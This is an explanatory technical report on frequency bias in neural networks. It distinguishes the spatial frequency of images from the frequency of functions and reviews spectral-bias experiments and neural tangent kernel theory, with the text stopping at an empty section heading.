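# Frequency bias in neural networks and their reliance on fragile high-frequency image features

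## What do low and high frequency mean for an image and for a function?

Frequency bias is a neural network's systematic preference for patterns that vary at one rate over patterns that vary at another. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. When a network learns a function, it tends to fit the slowly varying parts first, which researchers call spectral bias or the frequency principle. Yet networks that classify photographs come to depend in part on fine, faint detail that predicts the label but that people overlook, and small changes to this detail can change their answers.

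These two findings look contradictory, partly because the word "frequency" has two meanings. Spectral bias concerns function frequency, which is how rapidly a network's output varies as its whole input changes. Fine detail in a photograph has high spatial frequency, which means that brightness varies rapidly from one part of the picture to the next. A function can vary slowly with its input yet depend on fine detail, or the reverse, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from conflating the two meanings.

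### Image classifiers and how they learn

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "truck" or "frog". Its input is a list of brightness values, three for each pixel of a colour image (red, green and blue). Its output is a list of scores, one for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's scores are from the correct labels on a set of examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it calculates, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples, so one pass through the training set (an epoch) takes many steps. A standard model is a network trained this way on ordinary images, with accuracy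 as the only goal.

Much of the work on image frequency uses convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. Later layers apply the same operation to the outputs of earlier ones, so each of their outputs depends on a larger region of the image. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into square patches and repeatedly update each patch's representation using a weighted mixture of all the patches, with weights that depend on the patches' content.

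This report often refers to two datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, which are colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers usually give its photographs to networks at 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet image at that size is a list of 150,528.

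### Splitting an image into waves

*Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (Field, 1987) gives the example of a row of 18 pixels. Eighteen brightness values describe the row completely, and so do the strengths of 18 waves, nine sines and nine cosines, that add up to it. The Fourier transform converts the brightness values into wave strengths, and the inverse transform converts them back, with no information lost in either direction. A single pixel value gives the brightness at an exact position but no information about scale, while the strength of a wave measures variation at one exact scale across the whole row.

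In two dimensions, the waves are striped patterns that extend over the whole image. Each has an orientation, an amplitude (how strongly light and dark differ), a phase (where the stripes fall) and a spatial frequency, measured in cycles per image or cycles per pixel. The zero-frequency component is the image's average brightness. The fastest stripes along a row alternate light and dark at every pixel, which is half a cycle per pixel, or 16 cycles per image for CIFAR-10 and 112 for ImageNet at the usual size. The choice of unit matters when comparing experiments, because a wave of 10 cycles per image is rather fine detail in a CIFAR-10 picture (0.31 cycles per pixel) but very coarse in an ImageNet one (0.045).

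A low-pass filter takes an image's Fourier transform, removes every wave above a cutoff frequency, and converts the rest back into an image. A high-pass filter removes the waves below the cutoff instead.

Papers state the cutoff in different ways. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, keep only the frequencies inside a circle around zero frequency, with a radius measured in cycles per image. They use a radius of 11 for CIFAR-10 and 4.25 for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Images in both datasets are 32 by 32 pixels, so each colour channel's transform has 1,024 coefficients. The larger circle contains 377 of them (37%) and the smaller contains 61 (6%). Jo and Bengio tuned both radii so that people could still recognise the objects and digits, and found that the visible damage to the CIFAR-10 images tended to be in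 the background.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) use a square instead of the circle and give its full width, B. A low-pass filter with B = 15 keeps waves up to 7 cycles per image along each axis, so it removes more than a circular filter with a radius of 11. Their high-pass filter centres the square on the highest frequency. A larger B again means milder filtering, and at B = 31 on a 32-pixel image, the filter removes only the waves that are constant along at least one axis.

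After severe low-pass filtering, an ImageNet photograph looks like a few blobs of colour. After severe high-pass filtering, it is almost invisible to people, and Yin and colleagues had to rescale the pixel values to unit variance to make the remaining detail visible. A high-pass filtered picture that looks like a crisp line drawing in a published figure may therefore have been nearly uniform grey before rescaling.

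The outline of an object has power at both low and high spatial frequencies, so high frequency does not mean only texture or noise. A sharp edge is a sum of waves at many frequencies that all rise together at the edge. A low-pass filter therefore blurs the edge, and a high-pass filter reduces it to a thin line.

### How power falls with frequency

High-pass images are faint because photographs have little power in each fine wave. The power of a wave is the square of its amplitude, and the power spectrum of a set of images is the average power at each spatial frequency. Field measured this spectrum in six photographs of natural scenes from England and Greece, without buildings or roads. Amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, so power fell roughly as 1/f², where f is the spatial frequency.

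The result came from only six photographs, but it has held up well. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, traces it back to a 1957 paper by Deriugin on television signals, with independent rediscoveries in 1978 and 1987. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reported an exponent close to −2, over more than a tenfold range of frequency, in patches from the van Hateren collection of natural photographs. The law is approximate. Ruderman writes the exponent as −2 + η, where η is small, and Jo and Bengio note that η varies with the type of image. Some scenes, such as a field of grass and the night sky, do not follow the law at all, according to Field.

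If a wave at 1 cycle per image has a power of 1, then a wave at 2 cycles has a power of 1/4, a wave at 10 cycles 1/100, and a wave at 100 cycles 1/10,000. The wave at 100 cycles is a hundred times weaker in amplitude than the wave at 1 cycle, and amplitude is closer than power to what a viewer would notice.

Each octave, or doubling of frequency, contains the same total power, because higher-frequency waves are weaker on average but more numerous. On the two-dimensional plane of frequencies, the waves between f and 2f fill a ring of area π(2f)² − πf² = 3πf². Each octave therefore holds four times as many waves as the octave below it, and each of those waves has on average a quarter of the power of a wave in the octave below. For example, the total power between 2 and 4 cycles equals the total between 4 and 8. Field derives the 1/f² law from this equality. If the energy between f and nf is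 the same for every starting point f, then the integral of g(f) · 2πf over that range must be constant, and the only power spectrum g that satisfies this is g(f) = k/f², with k a constant.

We would expect equal energy per octave if natural scenes had no preferred scale. Walking away from a scene shifts its detail to higher frequencies but leaves the statistics of the picture the same. Ruderman's plausible explanation is that objects can be at any distance from the viewer and so can appear at any size. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) repeats a more specific explanation from earlier work, that a natural image resembles a collage of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law.

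Each high-frequency wave in an image is very weak, but there are so many that their total power is substantial. In a 32×32-pixel image, the octave from 8 to 16 cycles contains about 600 of the 1,024 coefficients. If the spectrum is exactly 1/f², those 600 together have about as much power as the nine or so coefficients between 1 and 2 cycles. This imbalance affects how networks learn from images, and it helps to explain why people can still recognise low-pass images. The CIFAR-10 filter with radius 11 discards 63% of the coefficients but, on an exact 1/f² spectrum, less than a fifth of the variation in brightness.

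Researchers also use the 1/f² spectrum as the baseline for calling a disturbance "high-frequency". Gaussian noise, an independent random change to every pixel, has equal power at all spatial frequencies. But Yin and colleagues class it as a high-frequency corruption because the share of its power at high frequencies is much larger than in a photograph.

### What people can see

Whether a person can see a wave depends on its frequency as well as its power. Vision scientists measure this with a contrast sensitivity function, which gives the smallest contrast an observer can detect on a uniform background at each spatial frequency. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) fits one such function to measurements from 18 studies. For patterns of light and dark, sensitivity peaks at around 2 to 5 cycles per degree of visual angle and drops rapidly at higher frequencies.

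In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) measured the finest detail people can see. They moved a display towards and away from 18 observers, which let them vary the resolution smoothly without resampling the picture. In central vision, the average limit for black-and-white patterns was 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree. The traditional standard of 20/20 vision implies 60 pixels per degree. Light scattering inside the eye, imperfect focusing by the lens, and the spacing between light-sensitive cells all contribute to the limit.

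Viewing distance matters because the unit is cycles per degree of visual angle. Suppose a 224-pixel photograph spans 4 degrees. Its finest horizontal wave, at 112 cycles per image, then has 28 cycles per degree, and an average observer can see it if the contrast is high enough. From twice the distance, the photograph spans about 2 degrees and the same wave has 56 cycles per degree, which the observer can no longer see. A claim that people cannot see some detail is therefore incomplete without a contrast and a viewing distance. In ordinary photographs, the finest waves tend to be hard to see because both their contrast and the eye's sensitivity to them are low.

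### The frequency of a function

A function's frequency, unlike an image's, describes how its output changes from one image to another. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value, which means 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10. A small change to the image is a short step in this space, and a straight line between two points is a gradual blend of one image into another. A function has low frequency if its output changes slowly and smoothly along such lines, and high frequency if its output goes up and down many times.

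Measuring the frequencies in a real network's function is difficult because a full Fourier transform over thousands of input dimensions would take an impossible number of samples. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) instead samples along lines between images. It blends two photographs in equal steps, typically producing 50 to 100 intermediate images, and takes the Fourier transform of the network's outputs along that path.

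An image of four pixels in a row is enough to show that the two kinds of frequency are independent. Define one function that adds and subtracts alternate pixels,

g(x) = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄,

and another that is a rapid sine of the average brightness m,

h(x) = sin(20πm).

| Image | g(x) | h(x) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| (5.1, 4.9, 5.1, 4.9) | 0.4 | 0 |
| (5.025, 5.025, 5.025, 5.025) | 0 | 1 |
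| (5.075, 5.075, 5.075, 5.075) | 0 | −1 |

The function g is smooth because it is linear, so its output changes at a constant rate along any straight line. Yet it responds only to the finest detail that four pixels can hold, the light-dark-light-dark pattern in the second row, and gives 0 for every uniform image. The function h depends only on average brightness, the lowest spatial frequency, so the alternating pattern has no effect on it. But h is a high-frequency function, because its output completes a cycle each time the average brightness rises by 0.1.

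Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use a test function that lets them set spatial frequency and function frequency separately: S(X) = α(1 + sin(2πf⟨X, V⟩)). V is an image-shaped pattern that sets the spatial frequency, f sets the function frequency, and α sets the strength. The term ⟨X, V⟩ measures how much of the pattern the image X contains. They mix S into the training labels as noise and observe how readily a network fits it.

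A smooth function such as g can still be very sensitive to changes in its input. In the table, g changes by 0.4 although no pixel changes by more than 0.1, and the same rule applied to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would produce a change of about 307. This sensitivity depends on how steep the function is, which is a separate property from how often it oscillates.

### Adversarial perturbations and their size

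An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model answer wrongly. People can still classify the altered image fairly easily, but the network mislabels it. Jo and Bengio note that it usually does so with very high confidence. The change has to be chosen because random noise of the same size generally does much less damage.

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The change from (5, 5, 5, 5) to (5.1, 4.9, 5.1, 4.9) has an ℓ2 norm of 0.2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1. A common limit for CIFAR-10, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, or about 0.03. If all 3,072 values in an image change by that amount, the ℓ2 norm is about 1.7. Unlike an ℓ∞ limit, an ℓ2 limit allows a large change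 to a few pixels.

Neither norm inherently favours coarse or fine patterns. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of squared pixel changes equals the total power of the perturbation's waves, up to a constant set by the scaling of the transform. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit can therefore use the whole limit at any spatial frequency. An amount of power that adds only slightly to a photograph's coarse waves may be many times the power already in its fine ones.

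Adversarial training is the most popular defence. For each batch of images, it searches within the size limit for perturbations that raise the network's loss, usually by taking gradient steps on the pixels with the weights fixed. It then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their correct labels. Jo and Bengio caution that such methods tend to rely on one technique for generating perturbations, so the network is not guaranteed to resist perturbations generated by another. The choice of norm and size limit also matters. A network that resists ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 may still fail when an attacker makes larger changes to fewer pixels.

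## Do networks fit low frequencies first?

Networks fit low frequencies first in most of the settings that researchers have tried. Two groups found this independently in the summer of 2018. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) called it spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, which they first posted in June 2018 and published at a machine-learning conference the following year. Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) called it the frequency principle, or F-Principle, in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, which they posted on 3 July 2018. Rahaman and colleagues describe the other group's work as concurrent and independent.

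### Fitting a sum of sine waves

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers choose the frequencies in the target function. Rahaman and colleagues summed ten sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles in steps of 5, and sampled the result at 200 evenly spaced points. They then trained a network to output the sum's value at each point. Even the fastest wave has four points per cycle, so the samples are enough to determine all ten waves.

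The network had six layers of 256 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through an activation function, a fixed curve that lets the network represent more than straight lines. Here it was the ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. Training ran for 80,000 steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Every step used all 200 points, so random batch selection could not affect the result. Every 100 steps, Rahaman and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the network's output and divided each wave's strength in the output by its strength in the target, so a value near 1 meant the network had learned that wave. They averaged the results over ten runs with different phases.

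When all ten waves had the same amplitude, the network learned the slow ones first. It still did when the amplitude rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. This second version is a demanding test because the squared error from a missing wave is proportional to the square of its amplitude. If the network's output starts near zero, the slowest wave accounts for about 0.3% of the initial loss and the fastest for about 26%, so a procedure that always removed the largest error first would have started with the fastest wave.

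Xu and colleagues ran a similar test with a different network. Their target was sin(x) + 2 sin(3x) + 3 sin(5x), rounded to the nearest multiple of 2 to form a staircase and sampled at 600 points. The network had four hidden layers and used tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function. It learned the three main waves in order of increasing frequency, even though the highest-frequency wave had the largest amplitude. Xu and colleagues report the same order for several other simple targets, including |x| and x², with either activation function and with either plain gradient descent or Adam.

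Rahaman and colleagues also tested how well a trained network retains each frequency when its weights change. They trained a network on nine waves of equal amplitude, moved its weights a set distance in a random direction, and measured how much of each wave remained, averaging over 100 directions. The high-frequency waves were much less robust than the low-frequency ones. This suggests that a network needs finely tuned weights, from a small region of the space of possible weights, to produce a fast oscillation. The result makes it less surprising that networks learn low frequencies first, but it doesn't show the order of learning because the network had already finished training.

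A further experiment tested which networks can fit high frequencies at all, using a single spike as the target, which has equal strength at every frequency. Deeper networks fitted the higher frequencies considerably better, while extra width helped much less, even though the experiment increased width exponentially and depth only linearly. A tight cap on the size of the weights stopped the network from learning the higher frequencies. This fits with the sine-wave experiment, where the weights grew as the network fitted faster waves.

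### Noise that the network learns late

A full Fourier transform is impractical for images, so Rahaman and colleagues first tested image data indirectly. They took two classes of images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, and set the target to 0 for one class and 1 for the other. They then added the noise β sin(k‖x‖) to this target, where ‖x‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the image, k sets the function frequency and β sets the strength. The noise changes only the labels and depends only on an image's norm, so "high-frequency noise" here does not refer to fine detail in the digits.

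They then measured the network's error on separate images with clean labels, called the validation loss. Strong low-frequency noise raised the lowest validation loss reached during training, while the strength of high-frequency noise hardly affected it. With high-frequency noise, the validation loss fell early in training and then rose, while the training loss kept falling.

The network fits the clean labels first because they vary slowly across the space of images. At that point it performs well on new images. It then spends the rest of training fitting the noise, which makes its predictions worse.

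Rahaman and colleagues checked this explanation more directly in a second MNIST experiment. They used a Gaussian kernel, a formula that scores two images as similar if they are close in pixel space. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of values over the dataset that resemble waves of increasing frequency, so they can substitute for a Fourier transform. The researchers added noise to the target that was strongest in the highest-frequency patterns, then tracked how much of each pattern the network's output contained. The network matched the clean target at around the 200th iteration, when the validation loss was also lowest. It fitted the higher-frequency patterns only later.

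Xu and colleagues found the same sequence in one dimension. They trained a network on 300 noisy samples of a rounded sine wave and tested it on 6,000 points. The test loss reached its minimum when the network had captured the main wave, then rose as the network began to fit the high-frequency noise. These experiments show one reason why it can help to end training before the error on new data starts to rise, a common practice called early stopping.

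### Measuring the frequencies of real labels

In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) objected to the MNIST experiments because adding noise changes the labels that the network has to learn. They also pointed out that Rahaman and colleagues had examined only a six-layer, fully connected ReLU network trained with squared error, whereas most classifiers use cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability a network assigns to the correct class. They devised two methods that work with the original labels.

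The first is a projection. It finds the direction in pixel space along which the training images vary most, called the first principal component, and reduces each image to a single number, its position along that direction. The labels then become a function of one variable, and an ordinary one-dimensional Fourier transform (adapted to uneven spacing) gives the strength of each frequency. Applying the same transform to the network's outputs gives a relative error for each frequency k:

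Δ(k) = |network's strength at k − labels' strength at k| / |labels' strength at k|

Here each strength is a complex number, so the error includes phase as well as amplitude. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, this error fell first at the low frequencies and then gradually at the higher ones. The 2018 paper reported this result with squared error, and the 2019 paper repeated it with cross-entropy. Other directions gave similar results, but each projection covers only one direction.

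The second method, filtering, takes all directions into account at the cost of a coarser measurement. It replaces the label y of each training image with a weighted average over the whole training set, giving nearby images the most weight:

y_low(i) = Σⱼ yⱼ exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|²/2δ) / Σⱼ exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|²/2δ)

The average is the low-frequency part of the labels, and the remainder after subtracting it is the high-frequency part. The remainder is zero when an image's neighbours all share its label, and large when close neighbours have different labels. δ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and therefore the boundary between low and high frequency.

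Xu and colleagues applied this to a fully connected tanh network trained on MNIST with squared error, and to two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, a small one and the deep network VGG16. In all the cases they show, and for several values of δ, the network's error fell much faster on the low-frequency part than on the high-frequency part.

The labels of both datasets have most of their power at low frequencies along the directions that Xu and colleagues examined, so these measurements cannot fully separate the effect of frequency from the effect of strength. The real-data results are convincing mainly because they agree with sine-wave tests in which the high frequencies were stronger. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues later used the paths between images described earlier to find spectral bias in modern CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers too.

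Rahaman and colleagues also looked for a consequence of the bias in a CIFAR-10 classifier. If a network's output varies slowly across pixel space, the images it gives the same label should rarely form disconnected regions. They took pairs of images that a 20-layer convolutional network placed in the same class, including misclassified adversarial images, and searched for a path between them along which the predicted class never changed. They found one for every pair, and the paths were on average only 3% longer than a straight line. This is consistent with a slowly varying function, but it is weaker evidence than the frequency measurements, because a 3,072-dimensional space has many paths around any region with a different label.

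### A method with the opposite order

Some methods that improve a solution in small steps get the detail right before the broad shape. Xu and colleagues compared network training with one of these, a standard technique called the Jacobi method. They used both to solve the one-dimensional Poisson equation, which relates the curvature of an unknown function to a known source. The network learned by minimising an energy that is lowest at the solution, and its low frequencies again converged first. The Jacobi method, which repeatedly recalculates the value at each grid point from the values at its neighbours, removed the high-frequency errors first.

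Both methods were looking for the same solution, so the equation alone cannot explain the order in which they fit frequencies. Training the network for a while and then passing its output to the Jacobi method also reached a small error faster than either method alone, provided the switch was well timed.

### When the data lie on a complicated shape

So far, frequency has meant how rapidly a function varies across the whole input space. Real data usually occupy only a small part of that space. Very few of the possible grids of pixel values look like photographs, and researchers commonly assume that those few lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Rahaman and colleagues found that the more complicated this surface is, the more easily a network can learn a function that varies rapidly along it.

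They demonstrated this with curves in a plane. A number z between 0 and 1 gives the position along the curve, and the distance from the centre is 1 + ½ sin(2πLz). For L = 0 the curve is a circle, and for larger L it is a flower with L petals. The network receives a point's two coordinates and has to output a sum of sine waves in z, with frequencies from 20 to 200. With more petals, the network learned the high frequencies sooner and the spectral bias became clearly weaker.

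To see why, suppose the target is sin(2π · 20z), which oscillates 20 times along the curve. On a circle, the network has to produce a function that rises and falls 20 times around the circumference. On a flower with 20 petals, the same target equals 2(r − 1), where r is the distance from the centre. This function varies slowly in the plane because it only increases with distance, and the target oscillates because the curve moves towards and away from the centre as it follows the petals.

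More generally, the frequency of a function along the curve depends on its frequency in the plane and on how fast the curve moves through the plane as z increases. A convoluted curve covers more distance for the same change in z, so a function that has a low frequency in the plane can have a high frequency along the curve.

The result also held for classification. Rahaman and colleagues turned single waves with frequencies from 50 to 400 into two-class problems, and accuracy on the same wave improved as the number of petals increased. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights could both classify the points on a flower almost perfectly but give very different answers elsewhere in the plane, because the training data lie on the curve and constrain the function little away from it.

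Spectral bias therefore concerns frequency as measured in the network's input space. A labelling that changes rapidly from one photograph to the next along the data manifold may still be a low-frequency function of the pixel values, so a network may learn it early. For the same reason, how inputs are encoded can change what is easy to learn. The mapping from z to a flower is one such encoding, and designers use others to help networks fit high frequencies.

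### What weakens the effect

How clearly a network fits low frequencies before high ones depends heavily on the size of its initial weights. Xu and colleagues fitted a staircase-shaped function with initial weights drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 10. With small weights, the network's output was flat at first, and the trained network did well on new points. With large weights, the output fluctuated strongly before training began. The trained network fitted the training points but still fluctuated between them, and in such cases the order from low to high frequency was hard to see. Networks usually start with small weights, so most begin in the range where the effect is clear.

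The strength of the bias depends on the activation function. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, describe it as stronger for smooth functions such as tanh than for ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. These physicists rely on the bias to reconstruct functions from conformal field theory with small networks. Infinitely many functions satisfy their constraints, but training repeatedly led to a smooth one within a few per cent of the known answer. With ReLU, the results were less smooth and less accurate. The bias still occurs with ReLU, which the networks in the original sine-wave experiments used.

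The loss function can also affect how quickly a network learns high frequencies. Taking a derivative multiplies each wave by its frequency, so a loss that includes derivatives of the network's output gives more weight to high-frequency errors. Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, review examples in which such losses sped up the learning of high frequencies, though they sometimes made training less stable. The networks generally still learned low frequencies first. According to the review, nobody has yet rigorously compared the different types of loss across different problems.

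The synthetic tests all used evenly spaced samples, which is another simplification. Real datasets are dense in some regions and sparse in others, so the time a network needs to fit a given frequency also depends on the local density. The kernel theory of training accounts for this dependence and for much of the influence of activation functions.

### How general the finding is

The first experiments by Xu and colleagues covered networks with one to tens of hidden layers and tens to thousands of units in each, trained with plain gradient descent, its small-batch version or Adam. The 2025 review adds quasi-Newton methods, which use estimates of the loss's curvature as well as its slope. Ghosh and colleagues expected Adam to weaken the bias compared with plain gradient descent but saw no sign of this in their runs, which used small learning rates.

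Much of this breadth comes from one group's work, since Xu led the original frequency-principle experiments and co-wrote the review. But independent groups continue to find the effect in new settings. In *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, Heinlein and Taraz (2026) studied networks that predict how a physical system will evolve from its initial state. These networks combine basic shapes, or modes, and one part of the network calculates how much of each mode to include. For two equations that describe waves and fluid flow, this part learned the amounts of the low-frequency modes better than those of the high-frequency modes. The low-frequency modes were also the strongest in the data, so this result separates the effect of frequency from that of strength less cleanly than the sine-wave experiments do.

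Recent authors differ in how firmly they assert spectral bias, partly because their claims differ. Ghosh and colleagues call it well documented, and experiments support it as a description of the order in which networks usually learn. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral methods*, still write of a "spectral bias hypothesis", and note that researchers have proposed it as the core principle behind the success of deep learning. The order of learning alone cannot establish that much larger claim.

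## Why does gradient descent fit low frequencies first?

The main explanation is that a training step on one input also changes the network's output on similar inputs. A low-frequency error has the same sign on neighbouring inputs, so their corrections add up, whereas the corrections for a high-frequency error largely cancel because its sign differs between neighbours. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which makes this idea precise enough to give a learning speed for each frequency.

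### From training steps to a kernel

Let f(x) be the network's output on an input x, and let eⱼ = f(xⱼ) − yⱼ be its error on training example j, where yⱼ is the correct value. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The gradient ∇f(xⱼ) lists how much the output on xⱼ would change for a small increase in each weight. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

Δθ = −η Σⱼ eⱼ ∇f(xⱼ)

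where θ is the list of all the weights and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The next step is to linearise the network, which means treating its output as changing in proportion to each weight. The change in the output on any input xᵢ is then the gradient at xᵢ multiplied by the change in the weights:

Δf(xᵢ) = −η Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) eⱼ, where K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its value for two inputs is large when the network's outputs on them depend on the same weights in the same way, so a gradient step to correct one output also changes the other.

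For very small steps, this equation holds for any network, but K depends on the weights and so changes during training. The theory avoids this problem by considering networks so wide that training changes each weight only slightly. The linear approximation made at the start then stays accurate throughout training. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) restates the theorem of Jacot and colleagues that, as the layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, K approaches a kernel that stays constant for any fixed length of training. Researchers call this the lazy or NTK regime.

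If K is constant, the errors on all the training examples follow the equation de/dt = −ηKe, where e is the list of errors. The errors affect one another, but the eigenvectors of K separate them. An eigenvector is a pattern of errors v that K rescales without changing its shape, so that Kv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. Any set of errors is a sum of these patterns, or modes. If mode k has coefficient cₖ, then

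cₖ(t) = cₖ(0) exp(−ηλₖt)

The error in each mode shrinks exponentially at a rate set by its eigenvalue, so modes with small eigenvalues are learned slowly. With a finite step size η, each update instead multiplies the error coefficient by 1 − ηλₖ, which gives nearly the same result when ηλₖ is small.

Two training examples show why the slow modes have high frequency. Suppose the two inputs are similar, so that K is 0.9 between them and 1 between each input and itself. If both errors are +1, each output moves towards its target at a speed of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If the errors are +1 and −1, the speed is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The network therefore corrects a shared error 19 times as fast as a difference between the two errors. Giving different outputs to neighbouring inputs requires a function that varies rapidly, so the slow mode is the high-frequency one.

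### Waves on a circle

To get a speed for each frequency, we need to know the modes and their eigenvalues. The simplest case is a set of inputs spread evenly around a circle, which Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) analysed in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*. They considered a two-layer ReLU network and trained only the first layer. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel between two inputs separated by an angle u is

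K(u) = (1 + cos u)(π − |u|) / 4π

This kernel depends on the angle between the inputs but not on where they are. The modes of any such kernel on a circle are sines and cosines. To see this, apply the kernel to a wave cos(kφ) by averaging the wave around each point θ with weights given by K:

∫ K(θ − φ) cos(kφ) dφ = cos(kθ) ∫ K(u) cos(ku) du

The substitution u = θ − φ splits the wave into a cosine part and a sine part, and the sine part integrates to zero because K is symmetric. The result is the original wave multiplied by the eigenvalue λₖ = ∫ K(u) cos(ku) du.

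The formula also shows why the eigenvalues fall with frequency. K has a broad peak centred on u = 0. A slow wave has almost the same value across much of the peak, so the integral is large. A fast wave goes up and down many times under the peak, and its positive and negative parts nearly cancel. The small remainder comes from the corner at the top of the peak, which results from the corner in the ReLU. The Fourier coefficients of a function with a corner fall as 1/k². Up to a common constant, the exact eigenvalues are 1/k² for odd frequencies from 3 upwards and (k² + 1)/(k² − 1)² for even ones. At k = 10, the formula for even frequencies gives 0.0103, close to 1/k² = 0.01.

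Suppose that λₖ = 1/k² and η = 1. The error at frequency k falls to 1% of its initial value when exp(−t/k²) = 0.01, so t = k² ln 100, or about 4.6k².

| Frequency k | Eigenvalue | Time to cut the error to 1% | Error left at t = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 460 | 95.5% |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 11,500 | 99.8% |

When the network has almost finished learning the slowest wave, it has barely started on the two faster ones. In this calculation, a wave's amplitude doesn't affect how long the network takes to learn it, because a stronger wave starts with a larger error but also produces larger corrections. This explains why networks in the sine-wave experiments learned slow waves first even when the fast waves were much stronger.

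Basri and colleagues tested the prediction that training time grows as k² by training networks on one pure wave at a time and measuring how long each took to reach an error of 5%. The measured exponent was 1.94 for both a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units and a network with five hidden layers, and 2.11 for a residual network (in which layers add their output to their input) with ten hidden layers. The researchers fitted the time scale to the data, so the test concerns only the exponent. But the agreement is impressive because the theory was derived for an extremely wide two-layer network, and two of these networks were much deeper.

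The same work found an exception in which a network cannot learn some fairly low frequencies. Each unit in a network usually adds a constant, called a bias term, to its weighted sum before applying the activation function. Without bias terms, a two-layer ReLU network on the circle can represent frequency 1 and every even frequency, but not 3, 5, 7 or any higher odd frequency. This is because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The linear part, z/2, contributes only frequency 1, while |z|/2 has the same value at opposite points of the circle and so contributes only even frequencies. When Basri and colleagues fitted such a network to 51 points from cos(3θ), it matched the points using even frequencies but fluctuated wildly between them. Adding bias terms removed the problem. A wave's eigenvalue, rather than its frequency, determines how quickly a network learns it, and lower frequencies usually but not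 always have larger eigenvalues.

### More than two dimensions

On a sphere, the kernel again depends only on the angle between inputs, and its modes are spherical harmonics, the equivalents of sines and cosines. A harmonic's degree measures its frequency. Harmonics of degree 1 are linear functions of the coordinates, and higher-degree harmonics oscillate more often across the sphere.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns these modes at speeds set by their eigenvalues. The result holds for finite-width networks with both layers trained. They also proved that networks too narrow to fit the whole target can still learn the modes with large eigenvalues. In experiments with ten-dimensional inputs and 4,096 hidden units, the network learned harmonics of degree 1, then 2, then 4, even when the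 higher degrees were stronger. The errors fell roughly exponentially, as the theory predicts.

The slowdown at high frequencies grows quickly with the number of input dimensions, D. When the degree k is much larger than D, the eigenvalues fall as 1/k^D, so doubling the frequency multiplies the learning time by 4 on a circle (D = 2) and by 8 on an ordinary sphere (D = 3). For images, D is much larger than any degree of interest (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). In this range, the lower bound that Cao and colleagues prove on the eigenvalues falls by a factor of roughly D for each extra degree.

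Part of the reason is that there are a vast number of independent functions on a high-dimensional space, even simple ones. Cao and colleagues note that n training examples can determine at most n independent components of the target. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but in its 3,072 dimensions there are about 4.7 million independent harmonics of degree 2 alone, so no training method could learn an arbitrary degree-2 function from those images.

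The degree of a harmonic measures function frequency, not spatial frequency. The function g described earlier, which adds and subtracts alternate pixels, is linear and so has degree 1, as does a function that adds up all the pixels. On a sphere with evenly spread data, the two have the same eigenvalue, so the theory predicts that a network would learn to detect the finest pixel pattern just as quickly as the overall brightness. Photographs are far from evenly spread, so this prediction does not directly apply to them.

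### When the data are unevenly spread

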